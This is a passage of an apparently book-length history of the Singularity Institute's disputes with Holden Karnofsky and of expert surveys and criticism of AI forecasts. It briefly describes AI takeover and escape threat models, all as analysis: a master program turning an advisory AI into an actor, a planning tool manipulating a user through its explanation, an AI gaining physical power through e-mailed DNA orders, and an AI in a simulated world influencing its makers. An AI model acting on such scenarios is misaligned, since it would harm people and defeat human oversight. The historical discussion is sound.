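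He wanted to see impressive achievements. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals and had produced little so far partly because they kept changing direction. They resisted his suggestion that they develop commercial products, since any general insight into building AGI might help someone build an unsafe one. He proposed harmless products such as speech recognition or translation. Their caution was consistent with their beliefs, but it meant donors could not tell whether the institute had any secret insights.

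### The argument with Tallinn

The staff had named Jaan Tallinn as one of their most impressive supporters. They said he had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one. Karnofsky telephoned him on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by e-mail into late June and published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

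Karnofsky thought that working on AI safety so early was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet existed. Tallinn put the chance that AI would kill everyone in double digits, and compared himself to a man with a terminal disease who will try anything. He likened the work to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what they imagined that their attempts to defuse it were the steps most likely to set it off.

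The e-mails were mostly about an AGI that Karnofsky imagined working like Google Maps. The user would give it a goal, and the program would predict and score the result of each possible action, then display the best plan without carrying it out. Tallinn replied that anyone could turn such a program into something far more dangerous by writing a short "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and then took that step. A master program that queried it for which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere could end human life.

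Karnofsky agreed that the design would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but thought greedy or reckless owners would ignore research on Friendly AI anyway. Tallinn thought developers would be tempted to have the program improve itself, since this would be the easiest way to make it more powerful. Karnofsky answered that a program able to do that could probably already design superweapons, so its owner would have little reason to take the extra risk.

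At the end Tallinn summed up what he thought Karnofsky had to believe. The first AGI would be of the Google Maps type, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to make an AGI of another kind. Tallinn put the chance of all this at less than 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky did not quite accept the summary. He thought it most likely that more limited AI systems would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. Each man thus accused the other of relying on too many uncertain steps. Tallinn was right that a long chain of conditions is unlikely to hold, but today's research also depends on such a chain to be useful.

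### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) posted his full critique on Less Wrong, where he expected to find everyone who would care about it. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

His first objection was that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the institute's proof of safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because the proof might use a wrong definition of safety, or the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world, and nobody would have tested the theory before everything depended on it. His second was that the institute had neglected the difference between agents, which act, and tools like Google Maps, which only advise. His third was that the institute's work would matter only if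 AGI arrived in a sudden jump. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

He expected the institute's work to have no effect. If it had one, he thought it would make extinction more likely, by encouraging people to build agents when tools would be safer.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky had read most of the institute's publications and found no clear answer to his objections, which he considered a failure of competence for a charity that wanted to warn the world. He was also disappointed by its endorsements. Supporters kept pointing him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no on-the-record statement that either man accepted the institute's specific views, and he thought their Summit talks showed that they disagreed with it.

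He accused the institute of avoiding feedback. A company that makes a bad product loses customers, but a charity doing speculative research can be wrong for years without noticing. He therefore wanted the institute to set itself demanding tests, such as winning over impressive people or inventing something useful and harmless. Its strategic plan and monthly updates were an improvement, but he found their goals either trivial, like designing a new website, or vague, like publishing more papers.

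Karnofsky found the claims about rationality especially unconvincing. Many people around the institute believed that they reasoned better than the general public, and they were setting up an organisation to train others. He had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but he pointed out that a person can write good essays about basketball without playing it well. He would have expected unusually rational people to have more achievements, such as successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. He feared that overconfidence was already doing harm, because it let the institute blame its critics' poor reasoning when its arguments failed to persuade them, and hire people who already agreed with it.

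He also thought the institute's activities did not match its goals. It wanted to create a theory of Friendly AI, and perhaps an AI, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, while Yudkowsky planned popular books. If the purpose was to make people more rational so that they would later support the AI work, it was even more important to test whether the staff had any special rationality to teach.

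Finally, he was troubled by the 2009 theft, which had cost more than a fifth of that year's budget, and by the lack of a satisfactory public explanation. He did like the sincerity of the people he had met and had a good impression of the new leaders. But he advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money into a fund for later grants instead of the institute, and suggested that this would do more for the institute's own mission.

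If many donors took the advice, others more than replaced them, since gifts to the institute rose in both 2012 and 2013.

### Did the silence of famous supporters matter?

The missing statements from Thiel and Kurzweil seriously weaken the institute's list of supporters. Thiel worried mainly that progress was too slow, and Kurzweil trusted open markets to keep AI safe, so neither man's support was evidence that serious people accepted the need for a theory of Friendly AI.

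Silence is much weaker evidence against the institute's claims. Suppose that a famous scientist who accepted them had only a one in five chance of saying so publicly, because the subject was embarrassing. Such a scientist would probably stay silent. The silence of a large group is stronger evidence, because if twenty such scientists were convinced, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be only about 1 per cent. But this calculation assumes that all twenty had studied the argument and judged it independently. Hofstadter had found that most of the scientists he asked dismissed the subject without looking at it closely.

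Kurzweil had published a different view of how to make AI safe. An informed person's disagreement is some evidence against a claim, but readers can judge his reasons for themselves and need not give his fame much weight. Thiel was an investor, so his opinion of how machines acquire goals would have been weak evidence either way.

Karnofsky's discussion of endorsements also leaves out Tallinn, who had told him, in an exchange they agreed to publish, that the institute's staff were very intelligent and understood the problem. In the same exchange, Tallinn said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This remark is second-hand and supports Yudkowsky's warnings more than the institute's ability to act on them, but it is still a more relevant endorsement than one from Thiel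 would have been.

### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser read the critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, before Karnofsky posted it. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favour. In a comment under the post, Muehlhauser added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes.

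He was harsher about its past in the discussion that followed. When supporters suggested that the institute had only been short of money, he replied that he had learned about donor databases, basic management and proper bookkeeping from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He had also telephoned the advisers when he became director. In Karnofsky's comment thread he reported that most were pleased and told him, "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!" Listing advisers who were never consulted is very poor evidence of scientific approval.

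Muehlhauser answered in full in July, in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He said the institute had few impressive endorsements because it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought it more significant that the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, now discussed Friendly AI. That is good evidence that experts took the subject seriously, but not that they would recommend the institute as a charity.

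He said the institute's activities did not yet match its goals because a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and the institute had to build a movement before it could find either. He also denied that its case depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. This argument is easier to accept than the one Karnofsky attacked, but it is less specific and gives a donor less reason to think that this institute's research would help.

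He made some concessions on rationality. He used the word as psychologists do, to mean how well people reason from their evidence towards their goals, and said worldly success was an imperfect measure of it. He still thought the institute's staff were more rational than most people, but admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated themselves. The Less Wrong survey later that year tends to support Karnofsky, since long-standing members were no better than newcomers at judging their own accuracy on its test question.

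Commenters also pressed the institute about the theft. One had told a friend studying accounting about the critique, particularly the theft, and the friend said he would never give money to a charity without audited accounts. The institute answered that it was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its records. Someone present at the board's discussion of the theft said the members had known that reporting it would lose them support. They reported it anyway, partly because dishonest employees often move from one charity to the next until somebody makes the crime public.

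In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky accepted that a program that only gave advice might turn out to be the best design, but said it would need the same kind of specialist. A program that makes plans has to understand what its user wants, predict the effects of actions, search an enormous number of possibilities and explain the result, and each of these steps can go wrong.

Explanation is the hardest to get right. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and you ask why, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible positions, which no human can check. The designers might instead program it to choose explanations that people will understand and that will prove accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a Less Wrong reader to show how this could fail. A sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program tells him he will certainly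 die soon, he kills himself in despair, and the prediction comes true at no cost.

Karnofsky had already tried to rule this out by specifying that his program would display its plans in a fixed way and not choose its words for their effect. But with a fixed display, the user may not understand the plan and may have to take it on trust. Yudkowsky's reply therefore weakens the claim that tools are safe by default. It does not show that agents are no more dangerous than tools, since a human who must approve a plan has a chance to refuse.

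He also disputed that the institute had been negligent. He argued that Good, Minsky, Vinge and Kurzweil had all thought about the problem without settling on tools as the answer, and that much ordinary software already acts without asking, as when a car changes its fuel mixture. In response to the 90 per cent chance of disaster, Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred brilliant people would miss something. Human values were complicated, he wrote, but not infinitely so. He said he had never claimed that a proof would guarantee safety, only that disaster was certain without one.

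The two men then discussed a more exact example, AIXI, which is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky suggested that a program could calculate AIXI's best plan, print it and answer questions about its effects, and that people could adjust the program until they liked the plan. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, such as the signals from a camera. Its designers can tell it to seek certain signals, but nobody knew how to give it a goal about the world outside, even in a toy universe. If he was right, the problem of specifying goals affects tools as well as agents. He was still planning to write up this problem properly, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's complaint that the institute had not explained itself.

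### Complaints about GiveWell's method

Supporters had objected to GiveWell's approach from the beginning. In 2010 a GiveWell reader told Karnofsky that its standard method could not handle Friendly AI, where even finding the right questions would be a huge advance. Karnofsky agreed and said the method was still developing. The complaint was fair, since nobody can count averted extinctions. But donors still have to choose, and if they can't measure results, the quality of the people and their work matters more.

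Others thought Karnofsky was using the wrong comparison. He compared the institute with every charity that asked for money, and held that the broader a charity's mission, the more impressive the charity had to be. Muehlhauser mainly wanted to show that the institute was a good choice for donors who already wanted to reduce the risk of extinction. In a comment on Muehlhauser's reply, a reader challenged Karnofsky to describe a hypothetical organisation that would pass his test, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within ten years if donors withheld their money.

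Another commenter said that the institute was making an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence. The reply was that a claim can have enormous consequences without being improbable, as with the warming effect of carbon dioxide. This is right about the danger from AI, but Karnofsky most wanted evidence for a different claim, that a particular small charity can reduce that danger.

### Comparing the two inquiries

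AAAI's panel of experts had the knowledge to judge whether a technical prediction fits what researchers know, but its chairs published a conclusion without the argument, so outsiders could only accept it on authority. The panel also did not examine the institute, so its conclusion can't help a donor judge the institute's competence.

Karnofsky's review has the opposite weakness. He gave his reasons at length, so readers could check them and the institute could answer, but he was a layman on the technical questions, though a careful one. He knew this, and in the e-mails of 2011 he told Tallinn that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". He could tell a well-run charity from a badly run one, and Muehlhauser's admissions suggest that Karnofsky was largely right about the organisation.

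In 2011 the panel's scepticism was the closest thing to such a consensus. He could reasonably have given it some weight, but not much, because he could not have known whether the panelists had considered the institute's argument or only Kurzweil's.

### The change of mind in 2016

Karnofsky kept in touch with the institute after it became MIRI. In a conversation about strategy in October 2013 (Open Philanthropy, 2013), he was still asking, "Who's doing what?" Yudkowsky said he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. In a conversation the following January (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophes in general and did not see a sharp line between them and threats to human survival.

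By 2016 Karnofsky had come to regard AI as one of the most important causes a philanthropist could support. He recalled that for some time he had seen Pascal's Mugging as his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters (Karnofsky, 2016). It had seemed to him that they accepted many of his doubts but donated because the goal was so important that even a minute chance of success was enough.

By then Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell and advised the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, though its staff expressed strong reservations about the quality of MIRI's research. Karnofsky had therefore changed his mind more about the cause than about the institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, after an outside expert praised some of MIRI's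 work, but it also gave OpenAI $30 million. Grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020 brought MIRI's total to roughly $14 million, more than eight times the institute's income in the year Karnofsky advised donors to stay away.

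## Polls of scientists and their published technical criticism

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that a broad enough consensus among better-informed people would change his mind about AI. Between 2008 and 2013 several people polled experts about what they expected, and the results varied considerably with the pollster and the group polled. Over the same years scientists published technical objections to the Singularity. Most of these critics had Kurzweil in mind, and few mentioned the institute's own worry about machines with the wrong goals.

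### Ten answers in an engineering magazine

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional society for engineers, ran a special report on the Singularity. The announcement, in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), criticized the debate as "too rarely a real argument" and too focused on avoiding death. Vinge, Rodney Brooks and Robin Hanson contributed essays. The editors also asked ten prominent people whether a singularity would happen.

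The table paraphrases their comments from IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008). The answers about timing come from a biology blogger's overview of the issue, also called *The Singularity* (2008).

| | Known for | Expected one within 70 years | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive science | No | Possible someday, but doubtful in the next couple of centuries |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founding Palm and Numenta | No | Machines will outdo humans, but without runaway growth |
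| John Casti | Simulations of complex systems | Yes | The idea is sound and only the timing is in question |
| T. J. Rodgers | Running a chip company | No | Does not believe in technological singularities |
| Eric Hahn | Software companies | Yes | Exciting, but better health and education would achieve more |
| Gordon Bell | Designing computers | No | Basically agrees, but cannot see the steps that lead there |
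| Steven Pinker | Psychology of language | No | There is no reason at all to believe in it |
| Gordon Moore | Co-founding Intel | No | Unlikely, at least for a long time |
| Jim Fruchterman | Text-recognition software | Yes | A major shift in the rate of change is plausible |
| Esther Dyson | Technology investment | No | More interested in a singularity that comes from biology |

Three out of ten is a low score, but the editors picked these people for their prominence, and few of them worked on AI. Moore, whose law Kurzweil relied on, called himself a sceptic and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." Pinker did give a reason. He listed domed cities, jet packs and other marvels he had heard about as a child that never arrived, and said processing power was not "pixie dust". He was right that people can imagine things that will never happen, but a list of failed predictions doesn't show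 which of today's predictions will fail, and someone could just as easily list successful ones.

Hawkins gave the most relevant answer, because he defined the singularity as Good's intelligence explosion and then said it would never happen. He argued that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time, and always runs into limits. He also thought that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which a better design does not supply. The usual reply is that growth can stop well above the human level. Machines can also pass on experience more easily than people can, because a trained program can be copied in minutes, while every child has to be taught. Hawkins did expect people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, which would have been enough to worry Yudkowsky.

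Nobody asked the ten respondents what goals such machines would have, so the poll offers no evidence about Friendly AI. IEEE Spectrum ran another poll nine years later, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), with a panel that included Kurzweil, Hanson and Brooks. Crowder (2017) noted that one respondent expected computers to match the brain by 2029 and another thought it might take "many hundred years".

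### Surveys of people who came to the conference

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel carried out a more systematic survey at a 2009 conference on AGI and reported it in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Ben Goertzel was then the institute's director of research. A popular version, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), described the 21 respondents as "leading specialists". According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they included six doctoral students and a patent attorney, though all but four said they were doing AI research.

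The median respondent gave a machine an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, meaning that judges could not tell its conversation from a human's. Respondents disagreed about which milestones would come first, and they thought that even $100 billion in extra funding would bring the dates forward by only a few years. They also disagreed about the chance of a bad outcome if the first such machine came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company.

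People who attend a conference on AGI have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on. AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, thought the respondents were probably much more optimistic than other experts about how soon AGI would arrive. The respondents also answered on paper under their own names, which may have discouraged answers that would look silly to colleagues.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom tried to survey a wider group. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" so as not to put anyone off. In their invitation, sent in 2012 and 2013, they urged people to answer even if the exercise seemed "futile or misguided".

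They approached people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. Of the last three columns, the first two give the median probability of superintelligence soon after high-level machine intelligence, and the third gives the average probability that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

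| | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

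Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came. Those groups supplied 68 per cent of the replies, so the figures in the bottom row mostly describe people who already knew the researchers and were interested in the subject. The hundred most cited authors are the better test of mainstream opinion, but 71 of them did not answer. About 15 of those who did gave 2050 or an earlier year. The share of the hundred who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2050 could therefore be anywhere from about 15 per cent, if all the non-respondents would have given later years, to 86 per cent, if none would have.

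The survey offers little support for a sudden intelligence explosion. The most cited authors gave a median chance of only 5 per cent that machines would go on to far outperform every human in most professions within two years, though they gave a 50 per cent chance that it would happen within thirty. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, which is a third of the figure from the AGI conferences but still more than most people would call negligible.

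An older poll suggests how much the answers depended on who was asked. In 2006 the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to results obtained by Müller and Bostrom, 123 people answered, of whom 41 per cent chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than fifty years. The question set a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, since a machine might do most jobs without simulating everything about a human mind, but the wording probably does not account for the whole difference.

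Bruce Klein, who worked for both Novamente and the institute, ran the least representative poll. In 2007 he asked people online when AI would surpass human intelligence, and received 888 replies from people AI Impacts describes as friends "of unspecified nature".

Experts were also poor at predicting how AI would advance. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, the most popular answers were cognitive science, architectures that combine many abilities in one system, and algorithms taken from neuroscience. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which the most capable systems of the 2020s combine, came fourth, fifth and sixth. An expert who is wrong about the method can still be right about the date, but partly by luck.

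### The AI Impacts survey of 2024

Katja Grace, a former visiting fellow of the institute, helped found AI Impacts, which has run much larger surveys since 2016 and published its fourth in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts e-mailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It had 1,580 respondents after removing some it had invited by mistake.

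| | Baum and colleagues | Müller and Bostrom | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | 2009 | 2012–13 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | 21 | 170 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | unknown | 31% | 10% |
| Milestone | Pass the Turing test | Do most professions as well as a typical person | Do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2040 | 2040 | 2042 |

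The dates are almost the same, but respondents in 2009 were looking 31 years ahead, while those in 2024 were looking only 18 years ahead, to a much harder milestone. The median date in the AI Impacts series moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Ordinary AI researchers in 2016 thus gave a date about two decades later than the conference-goers of 2009 to 2013 had, but by 2024 that gap had nearly closed.

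The survey also shows that such dates depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median year was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the respondents can't have held a single settled forecast.

The respondents were more worried than the 2009 AAAI report might suggest. Half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier. In a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Both results can be right, since people can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about other things.

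With a response rate of 10 per cent, the results could easily be biased, because worried people may be keener to answer. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented too, since those companies now publish less. All three surveys came from people with past or present ties to the institute. This means that the institute's circle was unusually interested in collecting the answers, though it doesn't make them false.

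### Nordmann and Jones on extrapolation

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, wrote the most general attack in the IEEE Spectrum issue. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, had seen the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, while he, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers get faster. He granted that charts of productivity rise steeply after about 1750, but attributed this to the spread of capitalism.

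Even if progress had accelerated in the past, he argued, that did not justify extending the curve indefinitely. Moore's law had held partly because chip-makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. No such plan existed for medicine or brain science. He described a forecast about devices that let people send signals from their brains to a computer. The devices managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006, so enthusiasts expected them to match the speed of speech by 2020.

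Growth of twentyfold every four years would have given 16,000 bits, or 2,000 letters, a minute by 2014, more than twice the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann thought the forecast ignored the real limit, the tiring concentration that each signal required. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that turned the attempted speech of paralysed patients into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. This was slower than the forecast, but much faster than Nordmann's argument gave reason to expect.

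Vinge answered him in the same issue and conceded a good deal. He wrote that using trends for outright forecasts "is asking for embarrassment" and claimed only that trends such as the improvement of hardware made a singularity possible. A reader made a sharper reply in the comments, writing that the history of acceleration was only supporting evidence and that the real question was whether anyone could build an AI that improved itself. Nordmann had discussed neither that question nor Friendly AI. His essay damages Kurzweil's forecasts, especially the ones with dates, but it does not affect Good's argument, which does not depend on a long historical trend.

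Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, addressed one technology, the tiny robots that Kurzweil expected to travel through the bloodstream, repair cells and scan the brain from inside. Jones compared the gap between existing nanotechnology and such robots to that between a horse-drawn buggy and interplanetary travel. He argued that a shrunken version of an ordinary machine would jam because, at that scale, water behaves like thick syrup, surfaces stick together, and molecules constantly knock everything about. Living cells work because their soft, flexible parts make use of this jostling.

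Supporters of nanotechnology replied that cells prove that tiny machines are possible. Jones agreed, but he thought useful ones would look more like biology than engineering and would take much longer to develop than Kurzweil expected.

Jones's objection applies slightly more widely than Nordmann's. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2008 that a superintelligent AI might gain power over the physical world by designing proteins, ordering the DNA for them by e-mail, and using the results to build more advanced machines. Jones's physics does not rule out the first stage of that plan, which is biological, but it gives some reason to doubt that the later stages would be quick. It has no bearing on whether an AI could become superintelligent.

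### Consciousness and the merger of humans and machines

Much of the IEEE Spectrum issue was about consciousness. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed a test in which a machine would concisely describe a picture, picking out the important objects and how they were related. They wrote that no program came close, and they called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems in AI. They were wrong about how long the problem would last, since ordinary chatbots now do this every day. Few people, though, would accept this as proof that chatbots are conscious.

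Whether machines can feel matters less to the institute than the magazine's readers may have assumed. A machine would not need feelings to be skilled at designing other machines, as Good's argument required, or at pursuing its goals, as Yudkowsky feared.

Brooks thought a true AGI would need to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old. He said this might take ten years or a hundred, and he strongly suspected it would not happen before 2030. He also saw no reason to fear the result, because people would put the same technology into their own bodies and so stay a step ahead of their robots.

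Brooks's last argument is one of the few in the issue that address the danger as well as the timing. It works only if people are about as easy to improve as machines. But brain implants require surgery and a long recovery, while the owner of an improved program can install it on thousands of computers overnight.

### Myers and the size of the brain's blueprint

In August 2010 Kurzweil told the audience at the institute's Summit that scientists would be able to reverse-engineer the human brain by about 2030. To show that the task was manageable, he estimated how much information the brain's design contains. The human genome has about three billion pairs of letters. At two bits each, that is six billion bits, or roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so he thought it would compress to about 50 million bytes. Perhaps half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes,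 or about a million lines of code.

P. Z. Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota, read a news report of the talk and wrote a furious blog post called "Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain". He argued that the genome mostly describes proteins and is not a program for a brain. A brain develops through an enormous number of interactions among those proteins, the cells they make up, and the cells' surroundings. Biologists could not reliably predict from a gene how its protein would fold, let alone what a hundred billion cells would do together.

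Kurzweil replied within days that Myers had not heard the talk and had misunderstood it. He said he expected scientists to scan and model the brain one region at a time, and had never proposed deriving it from the genome. He had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's basic design can't be infinitely complicated.

Kurzweil was right about what he had claimed, and the limit he described is real in a sense, since everything that distinguishes a human embryo's instructions from a mouse's fits into a fairly small file. But the size of a set of instructions is a poor guide to how long it takes to understand what they produce. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. Myers was therefore right about the point that matters for a forecast, and Kurzweil's figure gives no reason to choose 2030 over 2130.

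The dispute is about one of Kurzweil's routes to intelligent machines. Researchers who take another route do not have to understand the brain first, just as the builders of aeroplanes did not have to understand feathers. Today's leading AI companies built their systems by training large networks on data, with only loose inspiration from neuroscience. Myers's post does not affect the arguments for an intelligence explosion or Friendly AI, because neither depends on copying a brain.

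### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and paid for a large institute for brain science, made a better argument with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in "The Singularity Isn't Near," published in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They accepted that hardware might keep improving for a while, but pointed out that faster hardware does not by itself produce the software. They argued that researchers would need to understand human intelligence scientifically to write software with human-level intelligence, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially.

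Allen and Greaves called the obstacle the "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. He said that software had improved at least as fast as hardware, and cited a standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

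Kurzweil's example is striking, but mathematicians had defined that problem exactly and could measure every improvement. Nobody in 2011 could state the problem of general intelligence as precisely. He also did not say how many more people had worked on the algorithms by the end. If the improvement needed ten times as many researchers each decade, it would be an example of the complexity brake.

Of the published criticisms, this one most weakens the case for an intelligence explosion. Good's series of improvements continues only if each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the brake makes it harder. Allen and Greaves gave good reasons to think the brake is real, but they did not measure it, and they were thinking of human scientists, whose numbers grow slowly. If machines could do the research, the number of researchers could grow as fast as people could make chips and improve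 programs, and that might be fast enough to overcome the brake.

The argument also has little bearing on Friendly AI. If the complexity brake delays superhuman machines until 2100, researchers will have more time to work out how to give them safe goals, but the problem will be the same.

### Aaronson on how far above humans a machine could be

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, wrote a blog post in 2008 called "The Singularity Is Far". He thought that people might well build machines as intelligent as humans if civilisation lasted long enough, but he saw no sign that it would happen within a few decades. Progress in transport and energy seemed to him to have slowed, and he was more worried about the climate and the oceans.

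Aaronson also drew on his own field to doubt the enthusiasts' claim that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above dogs. A dog can't learn quantum physics however long it tries, but a person with enough time, paper and patience can follow any computation step by step. In that sense, he argued, humans have already crossed the most important threshold. Someone who thought ten thousand times faster would be very impressive, but we could still understand what they had done by playing it back in slow motion.

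This is a good reply to Vinge's strongest claim, that nobody can understand anything about the world after the Singularity. It is much less comforting as a reply to Yudkowsky, because people have to understand a machine in time to stay in control of it. At ten thousand times human speed, a machine does a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. Its owners could in principle go through that reasoning afterwards, but it would take them a year, and by then the machine would be almost ten thousand years ahead.

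Aaronson's doubts about timing applied to Kurzweil's dates and, less directly, to the urgency of the institute's work. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

### Signs of academic acceptance

Supporters could point to some serious academic interest. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit and published a long paper on the Singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* the next year. He broke Good's argument into three steps: people would build a machine about as intelligent as they are, that machine would lead to a somewhat more intelligent one, and that one would lead to a machine far beyond any human. He cautiously allowed centuries for the first step, decades for the second and years for the third. He acknowledged that a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the process, and he thought human reluctance was more likely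 to prevent it than any natural limit on intelligence.

Chalmers discussed the institute's main concern at length. One of his suggestions was to develop an AI inside a simulated world, with no knowledge of ours, until its makers knew whether it was safe. But he acknowledged that the makers would have to observe the AI to learn anything from it, and that a sufficiently clever one might work out that they existed and find a way to influence them.

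The journal printed more than twenty replies in 2012. The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted the last step, because each gain in intelligence might be smaller than the one before, so that intelligence levelled off. Chalmers answered that there may well be a limit, but there is no particular reason to expect it just above the human level. His answer shows that superintelligence is possible, but judging whether an explosion is likely still requires evidence about the size of the gains.

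Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness, so his paper made the subject more respectable. The number of replies is weaker evidence of academic interest than it looks, because the contributors included Kurzweil, Goertzel, Hanson and Bostrom. Bostrom wrote his reply with Carl Shulman, who worked for the institute.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that Muehlhauser mentioned to Karnofsky, was the standard introduction to the field. The edition that came out at the end of 2009 discussed Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It presented Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but should expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. The discussion took up a few paragraphs near the end of a book of more than a thousand pages. Norvig had heard the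 case directly when he spoke at the 2007 Summit, but he and Russell had no need to please the institute. Thousands of students would now come across Friendly AI as a serious problem.

In 2011 Shulman acknowledged that very few academics rated the institute's research highly. He was in a good position to know and had no motive to make his employer look worse than it was, so his remark deserves more weight than a critic's would. However, it is an impression rather than a count, and few academics had read the research. The institute had published little in journals, where most of them would have looked.

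In 2012, nearly all the acceptance that supporters could show was of the question, not of the Singularity Institute. A textbook can mention a problem, and a philosopher can write a good paper on it, without endorsing the small charity that had been discussing it for ten years.

### What had changed by 2026

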